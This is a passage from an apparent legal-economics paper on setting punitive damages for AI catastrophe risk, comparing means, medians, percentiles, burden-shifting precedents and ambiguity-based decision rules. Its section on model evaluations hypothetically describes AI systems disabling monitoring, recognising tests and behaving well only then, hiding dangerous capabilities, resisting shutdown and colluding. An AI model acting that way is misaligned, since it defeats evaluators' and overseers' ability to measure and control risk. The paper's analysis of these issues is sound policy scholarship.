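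In court, witnesses also have a reason to exaggerate. If the plaintiffs' expert said 20% instead of 2%, an award based on the ordinary average would rise from $10.1 billion to $100 billion, while one based on the geometric mean would rise from $2 billion to about $6.3 billion. If the company's expert said 0.0002% instead of 0.02%, the ordinary-average award would barely change, but the geometric-mean award would fall to about $200 million. A witness who said zero, as seven participants in the 2022 tournament did, would reduce the geometric mean to zero.

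The median resists exaggeration better, but only if there are enough experts. With two experts, it equals the ordinary average. A court could appoint a larger panel, though using the median can then hide a serious split. If six experts estimate the probability at one in a million and five at 10%, the median award is $1 million and the average award is $45 billion.

### Why pricing expected harm needs the mean

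The best way to combine forecasts depends on which errors matter. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove that each common way of scoring forecasts has a matching way of combining them. The ordinary average matches a score that penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The geometric method matches a logarithmic score, which treats 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) likewise advises choosing a method according to how one will judge the forecasts. A method's success in forecasting contests therefore does not settle whether a court should use it to set damages.

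Weil's awards are meant to match expected harm, which requires using the mean probability. Suppose a system's chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, depending on a fact nobody can yet check. The expected harm is half of $10 billion plus half of $100 million, or $5.05 billion. An award based on the geometric mean would be about $1 billion, so a company that stood to earn $3 billion from releasing the system would go ahead, although the expected harm exceeds its gain by about $2 billion. On the illustrative range, a company whose award was based on the median would pay less than four cents for each dollar of expected harm.

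A jury could still defensibly use the geometric mean to combine the witnesses' testimony. But if it then thinks that several probabilities might be correct, it has to take their arithmetic mean, weighting each by how likely it is to be correct, or the award will not equal the expected harm.

### What companies would face

Nearly four-fifths of the illustrative range lies below 0.87%, so a court that based its award on the mean and later learned the true probability would usually find that the company had overpaid. Underpayments in the other cases offset these overpayments because the risks in those cases are so much larger.

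It also matters whether the jury averages the estimates. A jury that believes only one witness might end up anywhere in the range. The average award over many such juries is still $8.7 billion, but some awards approach $100 billion. If the company can pay only $20 billion, its expected payment falls to about $4.5 billion, whereas it could pay an $8.7 billion award in full. This noise would cut the deterrent almost in half even though the juries were unbiased.

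Companies could predict awards more easily if a statute or a standard jury instruction required the mean. They would no longer have to guess whether the same evidence would lead to an award of $316 million or $8.7 billion. They would still have to guess the highest estimate the jury would take seriously, and on the illustrative range, raising that ceiling from 1% to 10% adds $7.6 billion to the award.

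## The view that the wrongdoer should bear the uncertainty

An award based on the mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe makes a company expect to pay for the risk it created and no more. Under an older approach, courts resolve doubt about the amount of damages against the party whose wrong made that amount hard to know. A developer that released a dangerous AI system without measuring the danger would then pay based on a high estimate of the probability rather than the mean.

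### From a missing jewel to a Chicago cinema

The rule goes back to *Armory v. Delamirie*, a 1722 English case. A goldsmith kept a jewel from the plaintiff's ring, and the jury had to value it without seeing it. Porat and Stein (1997) recount in *Liability for Uncertainty* that the court told the jurors to "presume the strongest" against the goldsmith and give the jewel the highest value it could conceivably have had. The goldsmith could have settled its value by producing it.

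American antitrust cases applied the same idea to lost profits. Eastman Kodak had monopolised the trade in photographic supplies, and in 1910 it stopped selling to a dealer in Atlanta at dealers' prices. The dealer estimated its lost profits by taking its gross profits on Kodak goods over four earlier years and subtracting a guess at the extra cost of handling them. The jury awarded $7,914.66, and the trial court tripled it under antitrust law. In *Eastman Kodak v. Southern Photo Materials* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award. It held that a defendant whose wrong has made damages hard to calculate cannot complain that the calculation is inexact.

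In *Story Parchment Company v. Paterson Parchment Paper Company* (1931), three firms that dominated the market for parchment paper conspired against a new competitor and cut their prices below cost. Nobody could observe the prices the newcomer would have received without the conspiracy, or say exactly how much of the fall in its plant's value the conspiracy had caused. The jury awarded $65,000, which the trial court tripled. An appeals court rejected the award as speculation, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision.

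The U.S. Supreme Court stated the rule most fully in *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946). The owners of the Jackson Park Theatre in Chicago sued film distributors and rival cinemas that had conspired to control when each cinema could show new films. The Jackson Park had to wait until ten weeks after a film's downtown run, and by then most of the conspirators' cinemas had finished showing it. The owners offered two measures of their loss. Over five years, a comparable rival that received films a week earlier had taken in about $116,000 more than the Jackson Park, after film rental. The Jackson Park's own receipts had fallen by about $126,000 compared with the period when it could still get some films first.

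Neither figure showed what the cinema would have earned in a free market, because the conspiracy had prevented one. The jury awarded $120,000, which was tripled to $360,000, and the Court upheld the award. It said the wrongdoer must "bear the risk of the uncertainty which his own wrong has created". Otherwise, a wrongdoer whose actions destroyed all evidence of their effects would pay no damages.

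The antitrust cases favor plaintiffs less than *Armory* does. They allow a jury to use a reasonable estimate but do not require it to choose the highest one. The two estimates in *Bigelow* also differed by only about 8%, whereas the top of the illustrative range is 100,000 times the bottom. Some patent and trademark cases that the Court cited favor plaintiffs more than the antitrust cases do. The infringers had combined the plaintiff's property with other valuable elements in a single product, so nobody could tell how much of the profit each part had earned, and the plaintiffs recovered the entire profit.

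### Whether damage occurred, and how much

Under these cases, a plaintiff must still prove that the wrong caused some damage, but once that is clear, doubt about the amount does not defeat the claim. In *Story Parchment*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the rule against uncertain damages applies to losses that may not have resulted from the wrong at all.

Even when the damage is certain, a jury is not allowed to guess the amount. *Story Parchment* and *Bigelow* both require evidence from which the jury can reasonably infer it, such as past profits or the earnings of a similar business.

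Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented in *Bigelow* because he thought the owners needed solid proof that they had lost something before a jury estimated how much. Each film distributor might have favoured its own cinemas even without a conspiracy, and then the Jackson Park would have earned no more in a lawful market. In the goldsmith's case, by contrast, nobody disputed that he had taken a jewel.

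### The case for applying the rule to AI developers

Porat and Stein offer a theory that applies well beyond antitrust. They argue that when someone's negligence leaves other people less able to prove their case, the law should treat that loss as a harm in its own right, which they call evidential damage. It can occur even if no one destroys evidence. In one case they discuss, a man and his son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and no evidence showed how. A lifeguard might have saved them and would also have been a witness, so the court required the motel to prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths. In another, the US government had failed to monitor people's exposure to radiation from atomic tests, and the court required the government to prove that the tests had not caused their cancers.

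*Shifting the Burden of Proof on Causation* (2020) argues that courts should shift this burden to the defendant more often, particularly when the defendant concealed information or failed to gather it.

An AI developer is in a similar position to the motel and the government. It chooses which dangerous capabilities to test for, how much of the system's activity to log and how long to keep the records. If the developer in the clinical trial never tested for deception, the patients' expert must guess at inputs to Weil's formula that the developer could have measured. The patients could fairly argue that a company should not benefit from ignorance it chose.

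The cost of gathering evidence is another reason to favour the patients. In *The Information-Forcing Dilemma in Damages Law*, Chiang (2017) argues that the burden of proof should fall on whichever party can produce the evidence more cheaply. Chiang argues that the defendant has an advantage even though each side can demand the other's documents before trial, because the defendant knows which documents matter and whom to ask about them, and can create new ones.

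Porat and Stein argue that a defendant's better access to evidence is not enough to shift the burden, because the exchange of documents removes most of that advantage. They add that a defendant who loses whenever the evidence is ambiguous will be tempted to hide ambiguous evidence, even if its case is honest. For AI, Chiang's argument is stronger where the developer never ran a test, because there is no document to demand. Where a test produced a puzzling result, Porat and Stein's concern is serious, because engineers who expect a court to hold every doubt against their employer may stop writing their doubts down.

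### A catastrophe that never happened

The developer can reply that there was no catastrophe. The plaintiffs in the antitrust cases had lost money, whereas the only harm in the clinical trial is the patients' $10 million in injuries. Damages for a disaster that did not occur seem to fail the test in *Story Parchment* at the first step. Porat and Stein agree that someone who does not notice a driver speeding past can hardly sue over a risk that is known not to have materialized.

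The patients can answer that the wrong is the risk itself. Punitive damages would make the developer pay for exposing the public to the risk of a catastrophe, rather than compensate anyone for the catastrophe. The developer did expose the public to that risk, and only the size of the risk is uncertain, so the uncertainty affects only the amount of damages. The patients can sue because they were injured themselves, so they do not need a court to accept a claim for risk alone.

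This answer is coherent, but it is not enough to support the patients' case. If they have shown only that some risk existed, that risk may have been one in a million, for which the award would be $1 million. A jury that believed one of the forecasters who answered zero would find no risk at all. A version of Frankfurter's objection therefore still applies, because the patients should have to show a risk worth punishing before the court resolves doubts about its size in their favour.

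The missing evidence also mainly harms people who are not in court, because they bore most of the catastrophic risk. Porat and Stein argue partly from fairness to someone who has lost information needed to enforce a legal right, but the patients can recover for their illnesses without knowing the probability of human extinction. The rule therefore has to rest mainly on deterrence, which depends little on who collects the money.

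### Ignorance the developer did not cause

The rule in *Bigelow* covers uncertainty that the defendant's wrong created. The film distributors had prevented the market that would have shown what the Jackson Park theater could earn. But forecasters in 2022 still disagreed about the risk of extinction after four months of discussion, and developers' missing test results don't explain that disagreement. Most of the uncertainty would remain even if every company tested its systems thoroughly. Porat and Stein would hold people liable only for evidential damage that they caused through negligence. For example, a bystander who happens to look away from an accident owes the victim nothing for the lost testimony.

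The patients might reply that this shared ignorance endangered nobody until the developer released its system. Porat and Stein draw on a theory that people accept the risks they all impose on one another, such as those of ordinary driving, but not risks that only one side imposes. A developer imposes such a one-sided risk on the public, which is a good reason for it to pay for the risk. This is a weaker reason for it to pay more than the expected harm, because an award based on the mean already charges it for the possibility that the risk is high.

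A court could try to separate the uncertainty that tests could have resolved from the uncertainty that nobody knows how to reduce. Suppose there was between a 1% and a 100% chance that the system was capable of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and tests could have settled whether it was. Suppose also that a capable system would have had between a 0.01% and a 10% chance of causing one, and nobody knows how to narrow that range. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives the illustrative range of one in a million to one in ten.

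If each range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and the two are independent, the means are 21.5% and 1.45%. Their product is 0.31%, which gives an award of $3.1 billion. This is lower than the illustrative range's $8.7 billion because both factors must be high to produce a high total. If the court resolves only the doubt about the system's capability against the developer, it could use the 95th percentile, the value that the true figure has a 95% chance of falling below. That value is 79%, and the award rises to $11.5 billion. If the court uses the 95th percentile for both factors, the award is $56 billion, and most of the increase from $3.1 billion punishes the developer for something it could not have found out.

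The two are harder to separate in practice, because a developer's tests can also give some evidence of what a capable system would do, and experts will disagree about how much. But a court would only have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run, and courts already ask in negligence cases what a careful defendant would have done.

### Why neither strict nor lax proof draws out good evidence

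In work on compensatory damages, Chiang explains why it is hard to get good evidence about amounts. If a court requires precise proof, plaintiffs have a strong reason to gather evidence, but some who have plainly suffered a loss will receive nothing. A museum whose *Mona Lisa* was destroyed, for example, could not prove the painting's value to the nearest million. If the court instead makes its best guess, and those guesses are right on average, plaintiffs can expect the same award without paying for any evidence.

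The same logic applies to a developer deciding whether to test. Suppose a test would reveal the exact probability of catastrophe, the plaintiffs could obtain the result, and the developer could pay any award. On the illustrative range, a court using the mean would award $8.7 billion if the developer did not test. If it did test, the award could be anything from $1 million to $100 billion, but the average would still be $8.7 billion. The developer would gain nothing from the test unless it used the result to make the system safer.

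Resolving doubt against the company gives it a strong reason to test, which is the best argument for the rule. On the illustrative range, the 95th percentile is 5.6%, so a company that did not test would owe $56 billion. A company that did test would owe $8.7 billion on average, so the test is worth about $47.5 billion to it. But this incentive is too strong, because a company might spend $10 billion on a test whose result changed nobody's decisions. Where no such test exists, the threat of higher damages produces no information, though it may delay the release until somebody invents one.

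Chiang also doubts that courts will carry out such threats. American copyright law requires a copyright owner to prove only the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must then show which profits came from something else. When the company Polar Bear sued Timex for using its material in advertisements, it based its claim on all sales of the watch brand involved. The court rejected this, noting that the same method would let a plaintiff sue General Mills and simply cite its $11.5 billion in revenue. It required Polar Bear to link the profits to the infringement, which put much of the burden back on the plaintiff.

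Something similar happened in antitrust law, where *Story Parchment* was supposed to have established that the wrongdoer bears the uncertainty. A jury found that AT&T had cost its competitor MCI $600 million, which was tripled to $1.8 billion. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages because MCI had not separated the losses caused by AT&T's unlawful conduct from those caused by lawful competition. Chiang thinks the decision can't be reconciled with *Story Parchment*. If judges retreated from the rule when $1.8 billion was at stake, companies might reasonably expect them to do the same at $56 billion.

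Chiang would penalise a party only for negligently failing to produce evidence that was worth its cost. If both sides were negligent, the more negligent one would bear the penalty. A developer that skipped a $10 million test might then owe the $11.5 billion in the earlier example, while one that had tested responsibly would owe $3.1 billion. Chiang admits that judges would have little more than faint intuitions about what missing evidence was worth. Even so, developers would know how to avoid the penalty, unlike under a rule that resolved every doubt against them.

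### What the 95th percentile would cost

The antitrust cases do not require the 95th percentile, and neither does shifting the burden of proof to the company. Suppose the company must prove that the probability was more likely than not below some figure. On the illustrative range, it can do so for any figure above the median, so the award falls to $316 million. The award would be the same if the plaintiffs had to prove that the probability was more likely than not above some figure. It rises to $56 billion only if the company must show with 95% certainty that the probability was below the figure, which is a heightened standard of proof applied to the defendant.

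Porat and Stein imagine a plant whose radiation raises the number of cancers nearby from 75 a year to 100, with no way to tell which patients it harmed. They would have the plant pay each of the 100 patients a quarter of their loss, and they reject paying everyone in full as excessive. Applied to AI, their method supports an award equal to the expected harm rather than a larger one, and using the mean probability already gives that award.

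| Figure the court uses | Probability | Award | Multiple of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.032% | $316 million | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.87% | $8.7 billion | 1 |
| 90th percentile | 3.2% | $31.6 billion | 3.6 |
| 95th percentile | 5.6% | $56.2 billion | 6.5 |
| 99th percentile | 8.9% | $89.1 billion | 10.3 |
| Top of the range | 10% | $100 billion | 11.5 |

A company that expected to pay $56 billion would cancel a release worth $20 billion, even though the expected harm was only $8.7 billion. The overpayment might do some good if most dangerous releases escaped liability. If only about 15% of dangerous releases led to a near-miss and a lawsuit, companies would expect to pay roughly the right amount. But that would be a coincidence, and a court could correct for missed cases directly.

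The rule could also weaken the incentive to reduce risk. A company that can pay at most $20 billion loses everything whether the award is $56 billion or $21 billion. On the illustrative range, it would have to lower the highest credible probability from 10% to about 3.4% before it saved any money. If the award were based on the mean instead, every reduction in that highest probability would save it money.

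Companies would find the awards hard to predict. Courts have no precedent for choosing a percentile, and moving from the 90th to the 99th nearly triples the award. A statute could set the percentile, but the parties would still dispute which estimates were credible. If the company proved that the probability could not exceed 1%, an award based on the 95th percentile would fall by $50 billion, compared with $7.6 billion for an award based on the mean.

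With only two witnesses, a jury would have little choice but to treat the higher estimate as the 95th percentile. If the company's expert said 0.02% and the plaintiffs' expert said 2%, the award would be $20 billion. If the plaintiffs' expert said 20%, the award would be $200 billion, and the company's expert could lower it only by persuading the jury to disregard the other witness.

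## The view that courts should award only what is firmly proved

In Texas, *Standards for Recovery of Exemplary Damages* requires a plaintiff seeking exemplary, or punitive, damages to prove fraud, malice or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, and courts may not shift that burden to the defendant. This standard requires a court to be more certain than "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil cases, but less certain than "beyond a reasonable doubt". If courts applied the same caution to the size of an award scaled to catastrophe risk, a developer would pay only for as much risk as the plaintiffs had firmly proved.

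### Why the law is cautious about punitive damages

Most American states take a similar approach. Of the 48 states that allow punitive damages, 32 require clear and convincing evidence, according to *Brief for Amici Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (Palmer, Fleming and Lilollari, 2025). California's *Civil Code section 3294* requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Colorado went further and required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, according to *Punitive Damages in Medical Malpractice Actions* (Cohen and Rainson, 2006).

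The main argument for the higher standard is that punitive damages resemble a criminal penalty, because they punish and stigmatise the defendant instead of compensating for a loss. A standard of proof also determines which side bears the risk of a mistake. The "more likely than not" standard treats a mistake against the defendant as no worse than one against the plaintiff, so a court that thinks wrongful punishment is worse should require stronger proof.

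The highest court in Massachusetts rejected this argument in *Armand Fontaine vs. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2026). A jury had ordered Philip Morris to pay $1 billion in punitive damages over a smoker's death from lung cancer, and the trial judge had cut that to about $56 million, seven times the compensatory damages. The company wanted the court to require clear and convincing evidence. Justice Wolohojian wrote that Massachusetts courts use that standard to protect basic rights, such as liberty and parental rights, whereas Philip Morris faced "merely a punitive financial penalty".

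The comparison with a criminal penalty is even weaker for Weil's awards. Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, so an award would express less condemnation and work more like a price for risk. Charging too little would also harm people, because developers would have too little reason to reduce the risk the public bears. But the sums could be far larger than in the Philip Morris case, and a company that owed $20 billion because a jury misjudged a probability would have a serious grievance.

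### Contract law and businesses with no history

Contract law limits damages in a similar way, although contract damages compensate rather than punish. Section 352 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement on contracts, a summary of the law for judges, denies damages "beyond an amount that the evidence permits to be established with reasonable certainty". *The New Business Rule and the Denial of Lost Profits* (1987) recounts that nineteenth-century judges first demanded complete certainty. They soon relaxed the rule because otherwise many people with real losses would have recovered nothing. One purpose of the rule was to stop juries from exposing businesses to unlimited risk.

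Some states later barred new businesses from recovering any lost profits, because they had no past profits on which to base a projection. In 1979 a federal court in Ohio found that the city of Toledo had clearly harmed a restaurant chain by revoking its permits, but refused to award lost profits. There is no history of AI catastrophes either, so the same rule would set their expected cost at zero. Most states have since abandoned the strict rule and let a new business try to prove its profits with reasonable certainty. Courts have also accepted the best evidence available, which would help plaintiffs in an AI case.

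### Which experts a jury may hear

A jury can weigh an expert's probability only if the judge admits the testimony. In *Daubert* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's methods are reliable. Under the current *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Open Casebook explains that the drafters added the more-likely-than-not standard to the text because some courts had failed to apply it to reliability. State courts, which would hear many AI cases, have their own rules.

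Under Rule 702, the judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable before the jury decides whether the figure is right. The judge might exclude a witness's personal estimate of the risk from all AI, especially once the company's lawyers quoted Hinton's remark that such estimates are wild guesses. The judge would be more likely to admit testimony from an engineer who had tested the defendant's system.

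Excluding expert testimony hurts the plaintiffs more than the company. If the judge excludes the plaintiffs' only expert on the probability of catastrophe, the catastrophe-scaled award is zero, however dangerous the system was, whereas the plaintiffs must still prove their case if the judge excludes the company's expert.

### Proving a probability

Applying a standard of proof to Weil's formula is confusing because the fact in dispute is itself a probability. A jury can be certain that a risk was small, or only suspect that it was large.

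Washington law allowed the indefinite confinement of a sex offender if a jury found, beyond a reasonable doubt, that he was likely to reoffend. Scott Brooks argued in *In re Det. of Brooks* (2001) that "likely" was too weak, since even clear and convincing evidence has to make a fact "highly probable". The Washington Supreme Court answered that he had confused the fact to be proved with the strength of the proof. The jury had to be sure that his chance of reoffending exceeded 50%, but not that he would reoffend. The court later overruled the decision on other grounds.

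The court treated the probability as a frequency, meaning that more than 50 of 100 similar offenders would reoffend. No one can count catastrophes among 100 similar AI systems. A jury can still be unsure of the probability if that probability depends on facts about the system, such as whether it can cause a catastrophe. But if the probability only measures the jury's own belief, the jury has nothing further to be sure about, and its best estimate is the only figure available.

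A court that accepts the distinction still has to decide what the plaintiffs must prove. It could require proof that a catastrophe was likely, that there was some risk of one, or that the probability was at least a certain level.

### Requiring proof that catastrophe was likely

Hardly any plaintiff could prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not. In the clinical trial the probability was 0.2%, and even for all AI by 2100, the 2026 panel's median estimate was only 10% if progress is rapid. Awards would be predictable because nearly all of them would be zero. Even a developer that released a system with a 49% chance of killing everyone could owe nothing for that risk.

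Laws on punitive damages do not generally require this much. The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* defines gross negligence as involving "an extreme degree of risk", which depends on both the probability and the magnitude of the potential harm. So a small probability might be enough if the harm is very large.

Texas courts have had trouble deciding how small a risk is too small to support punitive damages. A jury found by clear and convincing evidence that the tyre maker Goodyear's gross negligence had caused the death of Carl Rogers, an employee with an asbestos-related cancer. It set punitive damages at $15 million, but a legal cap reduced the total award to $2.89 million, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Tire Manufacturer Found Grossly Negligent on Appeal of Jury Verdict*. Goodyear had calculated that Rogers's exposure gave him only a 1 in 45,000 chance of developing the disease.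 The appeals court still upheld the finding of gross negligence, according to the advocacy group TCJL.

The Texas Supreme Court then took a stricter view in another case, in which a teenager sped out of a school car park on a Sunday and hit a pedestrian. The court ruled that this was not gross negligence, which requires more than a "remote possibility of injury" (HPY Law, *Texas Supreme Court Confirms Probability of Harm as Necessary Element*, 2019). Only two pedestrians had been in view, whereas on a weekday there might have been more than a hundred. Yet a month later the court declined to review the Goodyear case (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2019). Goodyear asked it to reconsider, warning that other employers already faced suits based on the same reasoning (Mealey's, *Employer Warns Texas Court About Gross Negligence Asbestos Ruling Fallout*, 2019).

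The Goodyear decision could help plaintiffs in an AI case. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 45,000 chance of one death is an expected harm of about $222, while the same chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is about $22 million.

### Requiring proof of some risk, then estimating its size

A more generous approach requires firm proof that the defendant deserves punishment but accepts weaker proof of the amount. Under Florida's *Punitive damages; burden of proof* (2025), the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that punitive damages are due, but only the "greater weight of the evidence" has to support the amount. This resembles the distinction in *Story Parchment* between whether damage occurred and how much.

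Since the probability of catastrophe affects the amount of the award, a Florida jury could use its best estimate of that probability. On the illustrative range, the mean gives an award of $8.7 billion. But "greater weight of the evidence" means "more likely than not", so a judge could tell the jury to award only the amount that the true expected harm more likely than not exceeds, which is the median award of $316 million. The statute does not settle which amount is right.

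It is also unclear what the plaintiffs would have to prove before the jury considered the amount. The American Law Institute's new rule on punitive damages requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant intended harm, recklessly disregarded a "substantial risk" or acted outrageously or maliciously. Hawaii's highest court adopted a draft of this rule (*Supreme Court of Hawai'i Adopts Draft § 39 of the Restatement*, 2025), and the institute's members approved the full volume in May 2026 (*Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, 2026). The patients in the clinical trial could probably show a substantial risk to themselves. In that case, this standard of proof would not screen out weak claims about catastrophe.

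If the substantial risk had to be the risk of catastrophe, small changes in the evidence could change the award by billions of dollars. Suppose a court treats one in 10,000 as the lowest substantial risk and requires 75% confidence that the true probability is higher. On the illustrative range, the jury can be only 60% confident, so the award is zero. If the plaintiffs then prove that the probability is at least one in 100,000, the jury's confidence rises to exactly 75%, and the award based on the mean becomes $10.9 billion. A company could hardly predict which outcome it would face.

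### Charging only for the risk that is proved

A court could avoid this jump by awarding damages only for the highest minimum risk that the plaintiffs have firmly proved. This is the approach in *Brooks*, except that the threshold depends on the evidence instead of being fixed at 50%.

Suppose "clear and convincing" means 75% confidence. The court would then use the 25th percentile, the value that the true probability has a 75% chance of exceeding. In the illustrative range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹, this is a quarter of the way up on a logarithmic scale, at 10⁻⁴·⁷⁵, or about 1 in 56,000. For a $1 trillion harm, the award would be about $18 million.

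| Confidence required | Probability proved | Award | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ("more likely than not") | 1 in 3,200 | $316 million | 3.6% |
| 75% | 1 in 56,000 | $18 million | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1 in 316,000 | $3.2 million | 0.04% |
| 95% | 1 in 562,000 | $1.8 million | 0.02% |

Courts rarely put numbers on these standards. The court in *Brooks* quoted an earlier judge's remark that such phrases are "quantitatively imprecise". On this range, every extra 20 percentage points of required confidence divides the award by ten, so a judge who thought "clear and convincing" meant 70% would allow $32 million and one who thought it meant 90% would allow $3.2 million. A statute could remove this variation by specifying a percentage.

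The parties would argue mainly about the lowest credible estimate. If the company's expert persuaded the jury that the probability might be as low as one in a billion, the award at 75% confidence would fall from $18 million to $100,000. If the plaintiffs proved the probability was at least one in 10,000, the award would instead rise to $562 million. If the jury thought there was more than a 25% chance that the risk was exactly zero, the plaintiffs would get nothing.

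### A lower bound from model evaluations

Plaintiffs would therefore need evidence that rules out very low probabilities, and tests of the system are the most promising source. Weil uses such tests to set a lower bound on the expected harm, adding up the expected harm from each route to catastrophe that evaluators have tested. If there is a 10% chance that a system can escape its developer's control, and a 0.1% chance that a system with this ability would escape and cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, this route adds $100 million to the lower bound. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil also lists broader warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and collusion with other AI systems.

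A total that leaves out untested routes can still exceed the true expected harm if the evaluators overestimate the probabilities for the routes they tested. To award only what is firmly proved, a court would also need conservative figures for each tested route.

Being conservative about every figure can make the award much too low. In the earlier example, the chance that the system is capable lies between 1% and 100%, and the chance that a capable system would cause a catastrophe lies between 0.01% and 10%. The 25th percentiles are about 3.2% and 0.056%, and an award based on their product is $18 million. The 25th percentile of the product itself is higher, because both probabilities are unlikely to be low at once, and it gives an award of $54 million. A court that required 75% confidence in each probability would in effect require 87% confidence in their product.

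Tests are better at measuring what a system can do than what it would do. Evaluators can set a task many times and count the successes, but the behaviour that leads to catastrophe may be very rare. Suppose a system disables its monitoring once in 1,000 trials. The best estimate of the rate is 0.1%, but the evaluators can only be 75% confident that the rate exceeds about 0.03%. If the system never disables its monitoring during the trials, the evaluators cannot prove any rate above zero, even though a system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 1,000 trials more than a third of the time.

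Even a precise rate applies only to the test scenario, so a witness would have to estimate how often real use resembles that scenario and whether anyone would stop the system before it caused a catastrophe. Those estimates depend on judgement, and the company could challenge them under Rule 702. Current evaluations can supply some of the inputs to Weil's bound, but not the whole probability.

Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes test results harder to trust. Suppose a system would misbehave in 1% of real cases, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators would measure a rate of 0.1%, and the company would owe a tenth of what it should. A system might also hide its dangerous abilities, which would lower the other half of the calculation. Tests can also overstate the risk, if a system treats an obvious test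 as a game and does things it would never do in real use. Evaluators could try to count only the tests that the system did not recognise, but they would have to prove which those were.

### What companies would pay, and whether they would test

The obvious drawback of this approach is that it deters companies only weakly. On the illustrative range, at 75% confidence, a company would pay about a fifth of a cent for each dollar of expected harm. It would go ahead with a release that earned $100 million despite an expected harm of $8.7 billion. Weil's defence of noisy awards does not help here, because the errors are meant to favour the company.

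Awarding only what is firmly proved would at least make the dollar amounts easier to predict and to defend on appeal. Raising the highest credible probability from 1% to 10% adds $7.6 billion to an award based on the mean but only about $8 million to an award under this view. In the clinical trial, an $18 million award would be less than twice the patients' compensation, well below the multiple of seven that the court upheld against Philip Morris, and most large developers could pay it.

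Awarding only what is firmly proved would also give companies a strong reason not to test their systems. If a test would reveal the exact probability and the plaintiffs could obtain the result, a company that tested would owe $8.7 billion on average, while one that did not would owe $18 million. Resolving doubts against the company has the opposite effect, because a company would then owe more if it did not test.

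The approach would therefore work much better if the law required testing. Suppose mandatory tests could narrow the probability to within a factor of ten, wherever it lay in the illustrative range. At 75% confidence, companies would then pay about 45 cents for each dollar of expected harm.

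## The view that courts should follow rules made for unknown probabilities

On a fourth view, courts should keep only the two ends of the range and apply a rule that decision theorists designed for people who do not know the odds. Any average or percentile depends on how likely each part of the range is. The illustrative range has a mean of 0.87% only because its probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and no court could prove that this spread was right.

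### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where a person knows the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where she does not. Knightian uncertainty, which economists also call ambiguity, means that nobody can justify a single probability. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes both the probability and the severity of AI risks in these terms. Even if that description is right, decision theory offers ways to put a number on the risk.

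The statistician Leonard Savage argued in the 1950s that a rational person acts as if she had a probability for every event, even with no statistics to base it on. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) replied that many reasonable people don't act this way and don't want to.

One of Ellsberg's examples uses two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, while urn B holds black and red balls in unknown numbers. A person wins $100 if she correctly guesses the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. Someone who prefers urn A when betting on black seems to think that black has less than a 50% chance in urn B. She also prefers urn A when betting on red, so she seems to think the same of red. The two chances must add up to 100%, so no probability fits her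 choices.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain these choices by supposing that the person has a set of possible probabilities instead of one. She works out the expected payoff of each option under every probability in the set, and judges the option by the lowest result. She then chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. In symbols, if C is the set of probabilities and u measures how much she values each outcome, she picks the option *f* that maximises

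min over P in C of E_P[u(*f*)]

Suppose she thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls. The expected payoff of a bet on either colour from urn B could be as low as $30, so she prefers urn A, where it is $50.

The rule also gives her a reason to hedge. If she tosses a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on in urn B, she has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and her lowest expected payoff rises to $50. Under ordinary expected utility theory, mixing two equally good bets cannot produce a better one.

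To apply maxmin, a court must first decide what counts as a bad result. It could count too little deterrence as bad, and measure it by how far the award falls short of the expected harm. The shortfall is largest when the probability is at the top of the range, where the expected harm is 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $100 billion. The court would therefore award $100 billion, the smallest amount that rules out a shortfall.

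The court might instead be more afraid of ruining a useful firm. It would then measure how far the award exceeds the expected harm. That excess is largest at the bottom of the probability range, where the expected harm is 0.000001 × $1 trillion, or $1 million, so $1 million is the largest award that could never be excessive. Maxmin therefore gives awards that differ by a factor of 100,000 on the same evidence, depending on which error the court fears more.

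### A weight on the worst case

Alpha-maxmin avoids these extremes by taking a weighted average of the worst case and the best case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed an early version in 1951. If α is the weight on the top of the range, the award is

α × $100 billion + (1 − α) × $1 million

With a weight of only 1%, this is $1 billion plus $990,000, so almost all of it comes from the top of the range.

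The weight works much like a probability. A court that puts a 1% weight on the one-in-ten probability makes the same award as a court that sees a 1% chance that the true probability is one in ten and a 99% chance that it is one in a million. A weight of about 0.3% would reproduce the median award of $316 million, and a weight of about 8.7% would reproduce the mean award of $8.7 billion. A court that cannot justify a probability of catastrophe will also struggle to justify choosing a weight of 0.3% over one of 8.7%.

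Defenders can reply that the weight expresses how cautious society wants to be, which is a value judgement a legislature can make without evidence about AI. That is a fair reply, but a legislature choosing between 0.3% and 8.7% would probably want to know how likely the top of the range was.

### Minimax regret

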